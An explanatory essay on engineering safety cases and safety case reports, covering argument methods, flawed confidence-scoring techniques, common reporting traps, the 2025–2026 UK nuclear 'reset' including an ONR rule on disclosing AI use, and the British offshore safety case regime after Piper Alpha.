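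Defenders reply that a safety argument can include compliance with standards. The Working Group's guidance organises arguments around risk, confidence and *conformance*, which means agreement with standards and regulations. In an argument about the press, the engineers could cite an electrical standard for the wiring and keep their own reasoning for the unusual parts of the controller. Companies already combine the two. QNX, for example, has to satisfy ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, and also present an argument, because the standard requires a safety case. A citation to a standard still needs a warrant explaining why the standard suits the system, which may take only a sentence if the system is familiar but could be most of the argument if it is new.

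The McDermid Square, a diagram in a 2007 British defence standard, turns this into a rule of thumb. The less familiar the problem and the solution, the more argument, evidence and independent review a project needs. Habli and colleagues derive two hypotheses from it, which they consider plausible but which nobody has yet tested. The first is that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make little difference to the wheel-braking software of a piloted airliner. The second is that such an argument would reduce dangerous events in software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. If both are true, both sides are partly right, Wassyng and colleagues about the braking software and the defenders about the taxiing software.

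Templates might make arguments easier to judge. Bloomfield and Rushby propose limiting arguments to five kinds of step. They would also have specialists develop theories, such as a theory of what makes a test procedure sound, separately from any one argument, so that many projects could use a theory experts had already examined. York researchers had similar hopes when they proposed reusable argument patterns in the 1990s, but Habli and colleagues found very few reports of anyone reusing them, especially between organisations. They attribute this mainly to how few people publish their experiences, so engineers may reuse patterns more often than published reports show.

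Other researchers have proposed translating arguments into symbolic logic so that a computer could check them. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, surveyed twenty papers that proposed this in some form. Few made explicit claims about its benefits, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. He also doubted that a proof would settle the hardest question, because someone would still have to judge whether the engineers had found all the hazards. Managers and maintenance engineers who cannot read the notation also cannot follow the reasoning.

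### False precision

A numerical measure of an argument's strength would be valuable if reviewers struggle to judge it, and researchers have proposed ways to calculate one since the 1990s. Typically, a reviewer scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into a level of confidence in the top claim. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve of these techniques. Graydon and Holloway reproduced each technique's published example, where there was one, then varied it to see whether the results stayed believable. They kept the original weights and rules wherever they could, to avoid the objection that they had misused the technique.

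Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the twelve. They did not endorse the other three, because two lacked a worked example that they could reproduce and the example for the third was not suited to variation.

One of the nine methods came from Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee. A reviewer using it scores each piece of evidence for sufficiency and insufficiency, and treats the remainder as uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway extended the published example, an argument over a system's hazards, to 21 hazards. In their first version, the evidence for each of hazards 1 to 20 scored 0.8 for sufficiency. They then supposed that the evidence for hazard 20 scored only 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.9 for insufficiency. Finally, they described hazards 1 to 19 as one broad hazard, without changing the system or its evidence.

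| Version | Sufficiency | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, good evidence | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Evidence for hazard 20 collapses | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Same collapse, hazards 1 to 19 merged | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

In the second row the technique rates the argument as acceptable, because sufficiency is far higher than uncertainty. A reviewer who trusted the total could overlook strong evidence that one hazard is out of control. In the third row the argument fails badly, although the only change is how the analyst divided up the hazards, which two competent analysts could easily do differently.

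Other techniques could give high scores despite weak evidence. In a published example from Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, the analyst is 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete, and the calculated confidence that the system is safe is about 89%. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence in the list to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86%. Under a third technique, two engineers known to be incompetent could earn top marks for a hazard log if they worked independently, attended the right workshops and had their incompetence documented. This was possible because one of the questions was only whether information about the staff's competence existed.

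The evidence in favour of the techniques was thin. Cyra and Górski tested theirs on 31 master's students. Its results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as the students differed from their own earlier judgements. That was encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same students' answers to set the technique's parameters. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. These were impressions, because the experts had no data on the technique's accuracy.

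Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should decide whether to put a critical system into service on the strength of these figures without much better evidence, though they do not claim that probability theory is at fault. *A Probabilistic Model of Belief in Safety Cases* presents a later technique that gives the expected values in situations where earlier techniques gave unrealistic ones. This removes some known faults, but Graydon and Holloway also wanted to know whether different analysts get similar answers, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system score alike, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The last would be especially hard to find out, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

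Some engineers defend the numbers on narrower grounds. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, treat them as starting points for finding weak spots, and compare their relative sizes without trusting the absolute values. In one of their examples, two pieces of evidence support a claim that an algorithm is correct. The engineers are 90% confident in the test results but think that tests alone give the claim only 17% support. They are 50% confident in a mathematical proof that nobody has checked, which would give the claim full support if correct. If either piece of evidence can support the claim independently, and nothing else does, confidence in the claim is

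1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17)(1 − 0.50 × 1.00) ≈ 0.58.

Making the engineers completely certain of the test results would add less than one percentage point to the total. If an expert checked the proof and raised confidence in it to 90%, the total would rise to about 92%, so the engineers should have the proof checked. They would make the same decision if the 17% were really 10% or 25%.

Hobbs and colleagues also used the method to find people whose judgment an argument relies on too heavily. They wrote an example argument for a train control system, with 42 pieces of evidence, and recorded who had approved each one and when. Their program flagged that a fictional reviewer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. It then calculated that doubting all her approvals would cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. A project would want to know that one hurried reviewer had approved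 almost all of its verification reports, although the decimals in that figure are meaningless.

This narrower use is easier to defend, but Graydon and Holloway's findings still count against it. An engineer who used Zhao and colleagues' formula to look for weak spots would conclude that the completeness of the hazard list hardly mattered, and would work on something else.

### Evidence that safety arguments help

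Defenders can answer each objection and still not have shown that safety arguments are worth their cost. NASA commissioned some of the work on this question. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015), in *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, described twelve uses of assurance cases in different industries. In 2017 the same three authors asked what it would mean for assurance cases to "work". They reviewed the literature, interviewed people about their experience, and extracted seven claims, which Habli and colleagues list. According to these claims, assurance cases:

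1. succeed where they are suitable;
2. are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone;
3. allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did;
4. organise information more effectively than conventional methods;
5. address modern certification challenges;
6. offer an efficient route to certification;
7. give a company a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

The first of the seven is close to circular, since one could always explain a failure by saying the system was unsuitable. Only the second and fourth are mainly about reasoning and how people record it. The third is about who answers for safety, and the last three are about certification and legal protection. None of the seven is a claim that accidents become rarer.

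Habli and colleagues judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor. The literature that Rinehart and colleagues reviewed contained very little systematic empirical work, and their interviews recorded what people said about their own practice. Habli and colleagues considered reports from large projects such as the Channel Tunnel little more than detailed anecdotes, and the systems differed too much to compare. All three authors work at York, where GSN began, so they had no obvious reason to play the evidence down. They did not conclude that safety cases fail, and they pointed out that nobody has established the value of most other safety activities either, which would include the prescriptive standards that Wassyng and colleagues prefer.

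Good studies are scarce because companies rarely publish their safety arguments or share their data, and few funders pay for this research. A controlled trial would also require a company to assure the same system twice, which managers are unlikely to approve. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) noted that little was known even about what safety experts saw as the benefits and problems of assurance cases.

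Habli and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask whether safety cases have any effect, because they at least take money from other safety work. They want researchers to explain how an argument is supposed to make a system safer and to test that explanation against a rival. For example, engineers writing an argument might find contradictions, and designers might then change the system. An observer inside a company could check both steps without waiting years for an accident. The observer might find that designers listen only to safety engineers they respect, or that the work improves only when engineers expect a regulator to examine it closely.

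Habli and colleagues give that last possibility as a hypothetical finding. If it were true, it would be hard to separate the value of an argument from the value of the regulator who reads it. The existing evidence does not separate them either. QNX changed its method while continuing to answer to outside auditors, so its experience cannot show what would have happened without them. The experiments on bias and the tests of confidence formulas did not involve regulators.

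Habli and colleagues sketched a study of aircraft software that would compare three ways of assuring it: an explicit argument in GSN, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to test whether engineers better understood how software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count dangerous events caused by software over five years of operation. The sketch lists prescriptive regulation as a background condition, along with the complexity of the system and the independence of the safety team. The study could therefore show whether writing an argument helps engineers working under a given set of rules, but not whether the rules should require one.

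## The safety case as a written report

Many people who depend on a safety argument had no part in making it. Operators, reviewers and regulators usually know it only through the safety case report.

ONR expects a nuclear company to write the report mainly for its own staff. Operators and maintenance workers use it to find the limits they must keep to, managers use it to make decisions, and engineers have to be able to update it when the plant changes. An independent reviewer, who may work for the same company, must also be able to check the report for mistakes in its reasoning. The regulator may also assess it to decide whether the company has met its legal duties.

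These readers need different things from the same text. An operator may need only a maximum temperature, while a reviewer needs the calculation behind it and the assumptions used. *Safety Case Development* points out that such conflicting demands can make a report's purpose unclear and its reasoning confused.

Companies usually split the report into layers. In the typical structure that ONR describes, an overall safety report covers the facility, its main hazards, its safety measures and the residual risk, and should make sense on its own. Supporting reports cover design, construction and operation, and are based on test data, calculations and training records. The company revises these documents throughout the life of the plant. A report on an early design can mostly state intentions, but a report on a working plant needs full arguments and evidence. ONR expects the company to review everything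 at least every ten years, unless it can justify a longer gap.

Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003), in *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, doubted that anyone should run a plant from the report, because staff work from procedures that change often and the company updates the report only periodically to match. They would worry about a company that relied mainly on the report to manage safety day to day. This is a good reason not to use the report as an operating manual, but a company can still copy the report's limits into its operating instructions, which is roughly what ONR wants. The report is then most useful to operators when someone proposes to change a limit and they need to know why it is there.

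### Ten headings and no argument

Kelly listed ten headings that standards typically expect in a report. The table pairs what he wanted under each heading with an invented entry for his industrial press, and none of the invented entries contains an argument.

| Heading | What Kelly wanted | Entry for the press |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The limits within which the argument holds, including exclusions such as sabotage | This report covers the control system for 20 years |
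| System description | An overview, with the version and the boundaries of the system | A drawing of the controller, version 3 |
| System hazards | A summary of the main hazards | The press may open or close unintentionally |
| Safety requirements | Requirements from customers, standards and hazard analysis | The press must halt if the controls jam |
| Risk assessment | The residual risk of each hazard, compared with a criterion | Both risks are low |
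| Risk reduction measures | How the design makes hazards rarer or less harmful | The controller has a halt function and a klaxon |
| Safety analysis and test | The evidence, and how it shows that the measures are sufficient | Engineers drew a fault tree and ran 400 tests |
| Safety management system | Evidence that the team carried out its safety plan | The team held six safety reviews |
| Development process | Why the tools and methods suited the level of risk | Programmers used an approved language |
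| Conclusions | The findings that should convince the reader | The press is acceptably safe |

Even if every entry in the last column were true and a checker could tick all ten headings, the conclusion would not follow from the other nine entries. A reader would not learn why the risks count as low, how the 400 tests relate to unintended closing, or whether the press stops quickly enough to save a hand.

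Kelly asked for reasoning in several places in his descriptions, so the headings are not to blame. He called the sections on risk reduction and safety analysis the "heart" of the argument about the product. The sections on management and development add a weaker argument, that people who worked carefully probably made a safe machine. The makers of the press could repair much of their report by adding a paragraph under "safety analysis" that lists the ways the controller could close the press and explains how the tests covered each one.

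Readers may be unable to follow a safety report even when it contains an argument. Kelly compared two short passages. The clear one stated that a system met a "defence in depth" requirement, named the physical barriers and the protection system that met it, and gave the section containing the evidence for each. The unclear one, from a real industrial report, carried forward some assumptions from a section of another document, then mentioned that "hazard 17" would need operating limits while more data were gathered. Readers could not tell what the assumptions or the limits were, so an operator could not have acted on the passage, even if there was a good argument behind it.

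### What the regulations asked for

Conlin and colleagues thought British regulations were partly responsible for reports like the invented one. They worked in engineering consultancy and at the University of Nottingham, and their paper developed ideas from expert advice to the Ladbroke Grove rail inquiry. They argued that introducing a safety case regime makes an industry think hard about its hazards, but that this thinking can stagnate because the regulations did not push duty holders to produce complete or strong arguments.

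The rules for chemical plants required a company to "demonstrate" certain things, which the official guidance explained as showing, justifying or making the case for them. In practice, companies often confined their argument to the risk assessment and only described everything else. For example, they described their safety controls without showing that they were fit for purpose. The risk assessment also tended to start too late. A refinery might analyse leaks of hydrofluoric acid in detail without ever explaining why it had chosen a process that needs the acid.

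The assessment criteria for railway safety cases also distinguished items that a company had to demonstrate from items that it only had to describe, so a company could comply by describing its safety management system. Conlin and colleagues wanted the company to explain why that system suited its own hazards and to address whether a different one would be better.

Conlin and colleagues proposed to judge reports by Toulmin's model. A sound argument would need a claim, data, warrants and backing, and a strong one would also need a qualifier and rebuttals. The report would include a plan for strengthening the argument over time, alongside the usual plan for reducing risk. They also asked whether regulations should set a standard of proof, such as "beyond a reasonable doubt" or "on a balance of probabilities". The choice would matter because a company could meet the lower standard while a serious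 doubt remained.

Conlin and colleagues based their criticism on professional experience and gave no count of the reports that had these faults. *Safety Case Development*, by researchers at York, is less critical. It describes the reasoning in most reports as sound but hidden, and treats the problem mainly as one of cost. The two groups may have read different kinds of report. The York researchers drew on aerospace, cars, nuclear power and railways, while Conlin and colleagues wrote mostly about chemical plants and thought that nuclear reports justified safety more rigorously.

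The disagreement matters because an editor can help when an argument is hard to find in a bad report, but when the argument is missing or wrong, engineers have to go back to the system and may have to change it.

### How reports go wrong

In *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), Kelly listed seven traps for people who produce safety cases and called the "document-centric view" the biggest. People fall into this trap when their aim is to produce a document, and they can then spend a great deal of money with no benefit to safety. This damages the reasoning in the most basic way, because people can produce the document without reasoning about safety at all.

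Treating the document as the goal also makes other faults more likely. Extra pages can then look like progress, a consultant can deliver the document as easily as the company's own engineers, a list of headings is enough to show when it is finished, and nobody has a reason to open it afterwards.

Lord Cullen heard evidence of all these faults at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash, in which two trains collided in west London and 31 people died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) summarised Cullen's criticisms of railway safety cases. Charles Haddon-Cave, a judge, had earlier led the review of a fatal Nimrod crash and found much the same faults in military reports.

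The length of a safety case mainly hides its reasoning. Cullen saw a tendency for reports to become bureaucratic, and thought it enough for a company to state which methods it had used to assess each risk and where readers could find the details. The York researchers likewise warned that the volume of low-level analysis could obscure the main argument. Length can also hide inconsistencies. The same researchers found surprising ones between the analyses in practical safety cases, and reviewers are more likely to miss them when the results are spread over many documents.

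Outsourcing a safety case can damage its reasoning. A railway inspector told Cullen that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective", and senior executives said they had been surprised by how much their own employees contributed. Consultants who have never worked at a site may not know, for example, that staff prop open a certain door, and will then write the argument as if it stays shut. ONR lists authors' ignorance of the facility and a lack of input from operators among the reasons reports fail to match the real plant.

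Conlin and colleagues were less convinced by the case for involving the workforce. They asked whether anyone would trust a plant's staff, rather than a seismologist, to judge ground stability in an earthquake zone. They also thought companies had better ways to involve employees than a document they would write only once. Their example supports hiring a seismologist but not handing over the whole argument, and they also warned that readers may lose confidence in a report if the people who wrote it were remote from operations. ONR takes a middle position, allowing a company to use contractors but requiring it to understand the report, be able to act on it, and involve the people who will use it.

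**Writing for compliance** damages the reasoning in a safety case when its writers look for wording that will satisfy the rules. Cullen found that companies wrote reports mainly to meet the regulations and not as working documents for improving safety. Kelly describes a similar trap, the "prescriptive safety case", in which the work becomes routine and produces a lot of detail that looks convincing but doesn't amount to an argument. Conlin and colleagues also blamed companies' own instructions, because following a template and auditing the result against it is easier than asking whether an activity is safe enough. ONR describes one result, in which a company makes its design decisions first and adds an ALARP argument at the end. People defending a choice already made are unlikely to find that a safer design was reasonably practicable.

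Leaving a safety case report unused does not weaken its argument at first, though the report helps nobody. Kelly called such reports "shelf-ware". The argument becomes outdated later, as the plant ages and engineers modify it. Each modification may be harmless on its own, but ONR warns that companies can overlook the combined effect. Eventually the argument may be sound only for the plant as it used to be.

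Kelly's four remaining traps affect the reasoning in different ways.

| Trap | What happens | Effect on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The "apologetic safety case" | Authors excuse a known fault so that developers can avoid a redesign | Damages it, because the authors have ruled out one answer in advance |
| Approximation to the truth | Authors claim that every identified hazard has acceptable controls, and cite a hazard log that tells a less simple story | Damages it, because the claim goes further than the evidence, although a reader who checks the log can find out |
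| Imbalance of skills | The company has people who can write an argument but nobody who can challenge it | Leaves existing damage undiscovered |
| Illusion of pictures | Large coloured diagrams make authors and readers overconfident | Hides gaps in it |

Haddon-Cave had seen GSN diagrams that were yards long and warned that complexity gives false comfort. A diagram of that size can be as hard to check as the prose it replaced.

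Poorly explained reasoning is a smaller problem than flawed reasoning, but it can lead to flaws. The York researchers thought that unclear reports were more likely to cause mistakes during later maintenance than to conceal existing ones. They noticed that authors often left out the formulas behind their calculations, so when the data changed, somebody had to work out the formula again or guess which simplifications the original engineer had made. A company that leaves a sound argument unclear is assuming that nothing important will change before it rewrites the report.

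### The case and the report in law and guidance

If a report can exist without an argument, lawmakers have to decide which to require. England's Building Safety Act 2022 followed the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London. The Act requires a safety case report for residential buildings that have at least two homes and are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. A "principal accountable person", often the owner or a management company, must prepare the report.

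Until 6 December 2024, the official guidance, *Preparing a safety case report*, described the report as a summary of the building's safety case. This implied that the accountable person must already have a larger safety case to summarise. The government then changed the wording, and the guidance no longer defines the report by reference to a separate case. In the current version, the report "sets out the building safety risks" and how the people responsible are managing them.

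The new wording is easier to follow, because a landlord who has never heard the term "safety case" can understand an instruction to write down the risks of fire and structural failure and what is being done about them. The revision also added much more detail about what to include, from the number and width of the staircases to the condition of the fire doors. However, an accountable person could supply most of this information without arguing that the building is safe, which is the same drawback that Conlin and colleagues identified in other industries.

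Under some of the guidance, accountable persons do have to give reasons. They have to describe how they are taking "all reasonable steps" to manage the risks, state how they know which fire standards the building meets and, if they have not acted on a recommendation from a risk assessment, explain why. Full answers would supply a good part of a safety argument, though the guidance does not use that term.

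The law also requires the principal accountable person to send the report to the Building Safety Regulator when the regulator tells them to apply for a *building assessment certificate*, and at any other time the regulator asks for it. The regulator issues the certificate if it is satisfied that the people responsible for the building are meeting their duties. A poor report can therefore cause trouble even for a landlord who manages a building well, because the regulator needs evidence of good management.

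Nuclear inspectors have more freedom to consider information outside the report. ONR acknowledges that companies differ over which documents belong to the safety case, and tells inspectors to judge its adequacy from the information available, wherever the company has put it. It also tells them not to insist on a particular notation. This makes it harder for a company to pass by filling in headings, and less likely that it will fail because a good argument is in an unexpected place. However, inspectors need more expertise to judge an argument than to check whether a report mentions a topic such as staircases.

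### The nuclear reform of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the British government set up a taskforce to find ways of delivering civil and military nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without reducing safety. In its final report that November, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the taskforce's head, Fingleton (2025), complained that safety cases had become longer, more complex and more technical. According to Fingleton, authors put technical detail ahead of clarity, so safety cases took up huge resources in companies and were harder for regulators to review.

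Fingleton blamed companies, which added material to avoid challenges from the regulator, and consultants, hired by both companies and regulators, who had little incentive to keep things simple. In the defence sector, several layers of reviewers also examined the same technical details. Fingleton wanted the first layer, the people who manage the risk directly, to do most of the technical review. The second would check that the first had followed a sound process and look closely only at high-risk areas, and the third would check the company's overall management and governance.

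The taskforce also heard that companies can misjudge the regulator, the reader they fear most. One duty holder had decided against a modular manufacturing method that could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it believed the regulator would not like it. The regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked for its view. Companies that guess what the regulator wants may well add pages to their safety cases that it does not want.

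Readers cannot check how common these problems are, because Fingleton did not cite individual consultation responses, partly so that people could speak openly. The report's most striking figure, documentation "in the tens of thousands of pages", covers environmental assessments and planning applications as well as safety cases. The taskforce was also mainly concerned with cost and delay. A long, expensive report can still contain a sound argument, so the complaint is better evidence that long reports hide their reasoning than that they damage it.

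Fingleton recommended a "reset" by March 2026 that would make safety cases shorter and return them to their original purpose of helping the duty holder to operate. The people closest to the hazards would lead the removal of redundant checks, and regulators would challenge unnecessary complexity. According to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* (2026), the government expected to complete all the taskforce's reforms by the end of 2027, if Parliament passed the necessary laws in time.

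ONR responded in June 2026 by replacing two of its guides for inspectors, which covered the purpose and content of safety cases and the ten-yearly reviews, with one. ONR said in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* that it wanted to help companies return to using safety cases to run their plants, rather than producing them mainly to satisfy a regulator. It also planned to revise its broader Safety Assessment Principles later in the year.

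According to ONR's revision note, the new guide is simpler and less repetitive but does not fundamentally change the standards ONR expects of companies. The word "reset" therefore overstates the change. So far, the reform has simplified the regulator's document. Companies' reports will become shorter only if the people who write them believe that inspectors will accept less, and if inspectors do accept it.

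Shortening a report also carries a risk. Cutting repetition makes the argument easier to see, but if the authors cut assumptions, or the reasons why a test supports a claim, reasoning that was hidden in the long report will be missing from the short one. ONR partly guards against this by asking for a clear trail from each claim to its evidence and for an open account of weaknesses and uncertainty.

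The revision note identifies one new expectation, on artificial intelligence (AI). A company should disclose where and how it has used AI in a safety case, including to draft text, compile arguments or carry out safety analysis. It must also oversee the work closely enough to be sure the material is fit for purpose. Fingleton had encouraged the industry to use AI as a tool for safety experts, and ONR's rule does not prevent this.

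Disclosure is useful because AI makes Kelly's biggest trap much easier to fall into. A language model can write a fluent paragraph under each of his ten headings in minutes, whether or not anyone has thought about the hazards. A reviewer who knows which passages came from a model can ask the engineers to explain the reasoning in them. Disclosure cannot show whether that reasoning is sound, and an engineer may approve a generated argument as carelessly as one written by a consultant.

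ONR's announcement gave no figures on whether reports had become shorter or whether operators used them more. Change will probably be slow, since many companies review their whole safety case only once every ten years. Page counts would be the easiest evidence to collect, but they would not show whether the argument had become clearer or just less thorough. It would be more informative to ask shift supervisors to find an operating limit in the report and explain what it protects against. ONR already mentions the lack of a "usability" test as one possible reason users cannot understand a report, and a company could run such a test without waiting for its next review.

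## The safety case as a legal regime

Nuclear inspectors may use a safety case report to decide whether a company can go ahead with its plans. Under British law on offshore oil and gas, nobody may operate a platform until the regulator has formally accepted the operator's written safety case, and the operator must then run the platform as the case describes. These rules came out of Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988.

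### Cullen's recommendations

Cullen's report appeared on 12 November 1990, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, summarised it in Parliament that day (Hansard, 1990). The disaster began with an explosion in the platform's gas compression module. Cullen blamed poor communication and weak management at Occidental, the operator, whose senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe.

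The Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha regularly and found faults. After an earlier accident, a court had fined Occidental over a breakdown in its permit-to-work system, which is meant to stop people from using equipment that others are repairing. The department's investigators later cited possible failings in that system as a factor in the disaster. Cullen concluded that the department had put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety.

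Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that operators should carry out a formal safety assessment of each installation and present it to the regulator as a safety case. The case would cover the company's safety management system, its controls on major hazards, and its arrangements for refuge, evacuation and rescue. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Operators would then audit themselves, and the regulator would check the audits. Cullen wanted most regulations to set goals, though he expected some detailed rules to remain. He also wanted a single offshore regulator within the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain.

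Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, asked Wakeham to confirm that the department had employed only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations when Piper Alpha exploded. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. The department had raised their pay by 23% but still found it hard to recruit. The two men may have been counting different groups of staff.

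HSE formally established an Offshore Safety Division in April 1991 (Barrell, 1992). The first offshore safety case regulations took effect in May 1993, and operators of existing installations had until the end of November 1995 to get their cases accepted. The government replaced the regulations in 2005 and again in 2015. According to HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*, operators in those two newer industries have also had to produce safety cases since April 2026.

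### One platform from design to dismantling

Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), a company planning a new gas platform in the North Sea must send the regulator a design notification while it can still change the design. The regulator must reply, even if only to say that it has no comments. This reduces the risk that a company will complete a design before anyone considers the safety case, as British Nuclear Fuels did twice at Sellafield.

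The company must submit its safety case at least six months before it starts operating the platform. The case must demonstrate that:

- the management system is adequate to ensure that the company complies with the law;
- the company has adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- it has evaluated the risks and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them.

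The company must also have an independent verifier check the equipment that could cause or prevent a major accident. The company must consider any reservations the verifier has, then state in its submission that its list of this equipment and its maintenance plan are suitable.

HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) gives inspectors 180 days to assess a new production platform.

| Days | Step |
|---|---|
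| 2–15 | HSE reviews the case briefly and returns it if it has little prospect of acceptance |
| 16–85 | Specialists read the parts assigned to them and write a note on each problem, called an "assessment issue" |
| 17–104 | The company answers the notes |
| 85–120 | The assessment manager checks whether HSE can still meet the decision date |
| Up to 170 | Specialists assess the answers and complete their findings |
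| 171–175 | The assessment manager recommends a decision |
| 176–180 | A more senior official, the "decision maker", accepts or rejects the case |
| After 180 | The company revises the case to include its answers |

HSE has separate procedures for "finely balanced" decisions and for differences of professional judgement, so it evidently expects competent assessors to disagree at times. It also tells specialists they need not reassess information it has already accepted. This saves time, but a mistake that one assessor missed could survive several later submissions.

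Once the regulator has accepted the case, the company must follow any procedure in it that may affect people's safety or the environment, and failing to do so is a criminal offence. If the case states that the crew tests the gas detectors every month, the company breaks the law by testing them every three months, even if no general regulation sets an interval. The company has a defence if following the procedure would have been unsafe in the circumstances and there was no time to revise the case.

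An inspector who visits a platform can hold the company only to what it wrote in its safety case, which gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. The assessor therefore has to reject vague cases.

On such a visit, inspectors should audit the platform against the accepted case, which Hopkins distinguishes from checking that hardware works or that documents are up to date. He suggests starting from the company's *bowtie diagrams*, which have an unwanted event, such as a gas leak, at the centre. The causes are on the left, with the controls that should stop each one, and the consequences are on the right, with the controls that should limit them. An inspector can pick a control and check whether the crew maintains and uses it.

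Suppose the company later wants to add a second compressor. If this is a material change, the company must submit a revised case at least three months in advance and wait for acceptance. It must also review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years and send the regulator a summary of the results.

The regulator can order a revision at any time, but it must give reasons and allow at least 28 days. If it rejects the company's revision, it may suspend the case, and the platform must stop operating until the regulator lifts the suspension. The regulator can also prohibit operation if it considers the proposed measures against major accidents insufficient. HSE's general powers to issue notices and prosecute also apply. The company needs acceptance one last time, for a revised case on how it will dismantle the platform.

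### Hopkins's five features

Hopkins drew on the British and Australian offshore rules to describe what he called a mature safety case regime. It has five features:

- a framework under which companies identify their hazards and manage them systematically;
- workforce involvement, in writing the case and during inspections;
- a requirement to make the case to the regulator, who accepts or rejects it;
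- a competent, independent and well-resourced regulator;
- a general duty on the operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Hopkins claims that the five features depend on each other and that a regime needs all of them to work. Without a requirement to make the case, a company can analyse its hazards badly and start work before any official notices. If nobody competent reads the case, acceptance becomes a formality. His example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, whose faulty safety case no external regulator examined. Without the general duty, a regulator who objects to a company's chosen standard may have no legal ground for demanding a better one.

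In 2012, Hopkins judged that the United States had the first two features but lacked the other three. He quoted the director of the American offshore regulator, who planned to leave most auditing to the companies: "We will do very few audits ourselves." The director feared that companies would otherwise let the government manage safety for them. Hopkins thought the agency was giving up the contact with companies that makes a regime work.

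Hopkins argues persuasively for the requirement to make the case, the regulator and the general duty. He has less support for the claim that all five are necessary, which would need a comparison with regimes that have only four. The claim is weakest for workforce involvement. Hopkins says unions often complain that companies and regulators do not implement it effectively, yet he treats the British and Australian regimes as models. Either a regime can work with less workforce involvement than he recommends, or these two work less well than he believes.

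### What ALARP adds

The general duty in Britain is to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) trace this standard in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. Regulators now divide risks into three regions. Some risks are too high for the system to be allowed to run under any circumstances, and others are so low that they need not be reduced further. The test of gross disproportion applies to the risks in between.

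An invented example shows why this is hard to apply. A platform has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that would kill ten people. Over 20 years, the expected number of deaths is

20 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.2.

A fire wall costing £500,000 would halve the chance of the fire and so save an expected 0.1 lives. If the company values a life at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000, and the wall costs 2.5 times that. The company may leave the wall out if "gross disproportion" begins at twice the benefit, but must build it if gross disproportion begins at three times.

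The result also depends on how likely the fire is. The next table keeps everything else the same.

| Yearly chance of the fire | Expected lives saved | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.025 | 10 |

No platform operates long enough to show which estimate is right. An analyst who wanted to avoid building the wall could choose the lowest defensible estimate, and an assessor would struggle to prove it wrong.

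According to Hopkins, HSE championed such calculations when offshore safety cases began, but later retreated from them because of methodological difficulties and relied increasingly on good industry practice. Under that approach, an inspector would ask whether operators of similar platforms build fire walls, regardless of the company's calculation.

Hopkins also objects to the calculations on moral grounds. He cites estimates from around 2000 that valued a life at $9.7 million in Japan and at most $0.9 million in Taiwan, and assumes that the figure for Nigeria would be even lower. A multinational pipeline company using such values could justify spending less than a hundredth as much to protect people in Nigeria as in Japan. This is a good reason not to let companies choose a different value for each country, but it is not an objection to a regulator that uses one value for everyone it protects.

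The retreat is also partial. Sujan and colleagues report that HSE recommends good practice first, then a cost-benefit analysis if a company claims that the cost of a measure is grossly disproportionate. The analysis can inform experts' judgement but not replace it. An inspector assessing a new kind of installation may find no established practice to compare it with, and then has to examine the company's argument more closely.

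Under ALARP, a regulator can insist on a measure even when an accident would be unlikely without it. Hopkins contrasts this with the general duty in American workplace law, which covers recognised hazards that are causing, or are "likely" to cause, death or serious harm. Dangerous plants have several layers of protection, so leaving out one automatic cutout seldom makes a death likely. An American inspector would struggle to use the general duty to demand the cutout, whereas a British inspector could point out that other plants have one.

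### Regimes compared

Many countries require companies to analyse major hazards. They differ in whether a company must put an argument to the regulator, and in what the regulator must decide before work starts.

| Regime | What the company must produce | What the regulator decides before operation |
|---|---|---|
| British and Australian offshore | A safety case for the installation | Whether to accept it |
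| British nuclear | Adequate safety cases, and arrangements for producing and assessing them | Whether to grant a site licence, and whether to permit later stages |
| British onshore chemicals | A safety report, for the most hazardous sites | What conclusions to send the company after examining the report |
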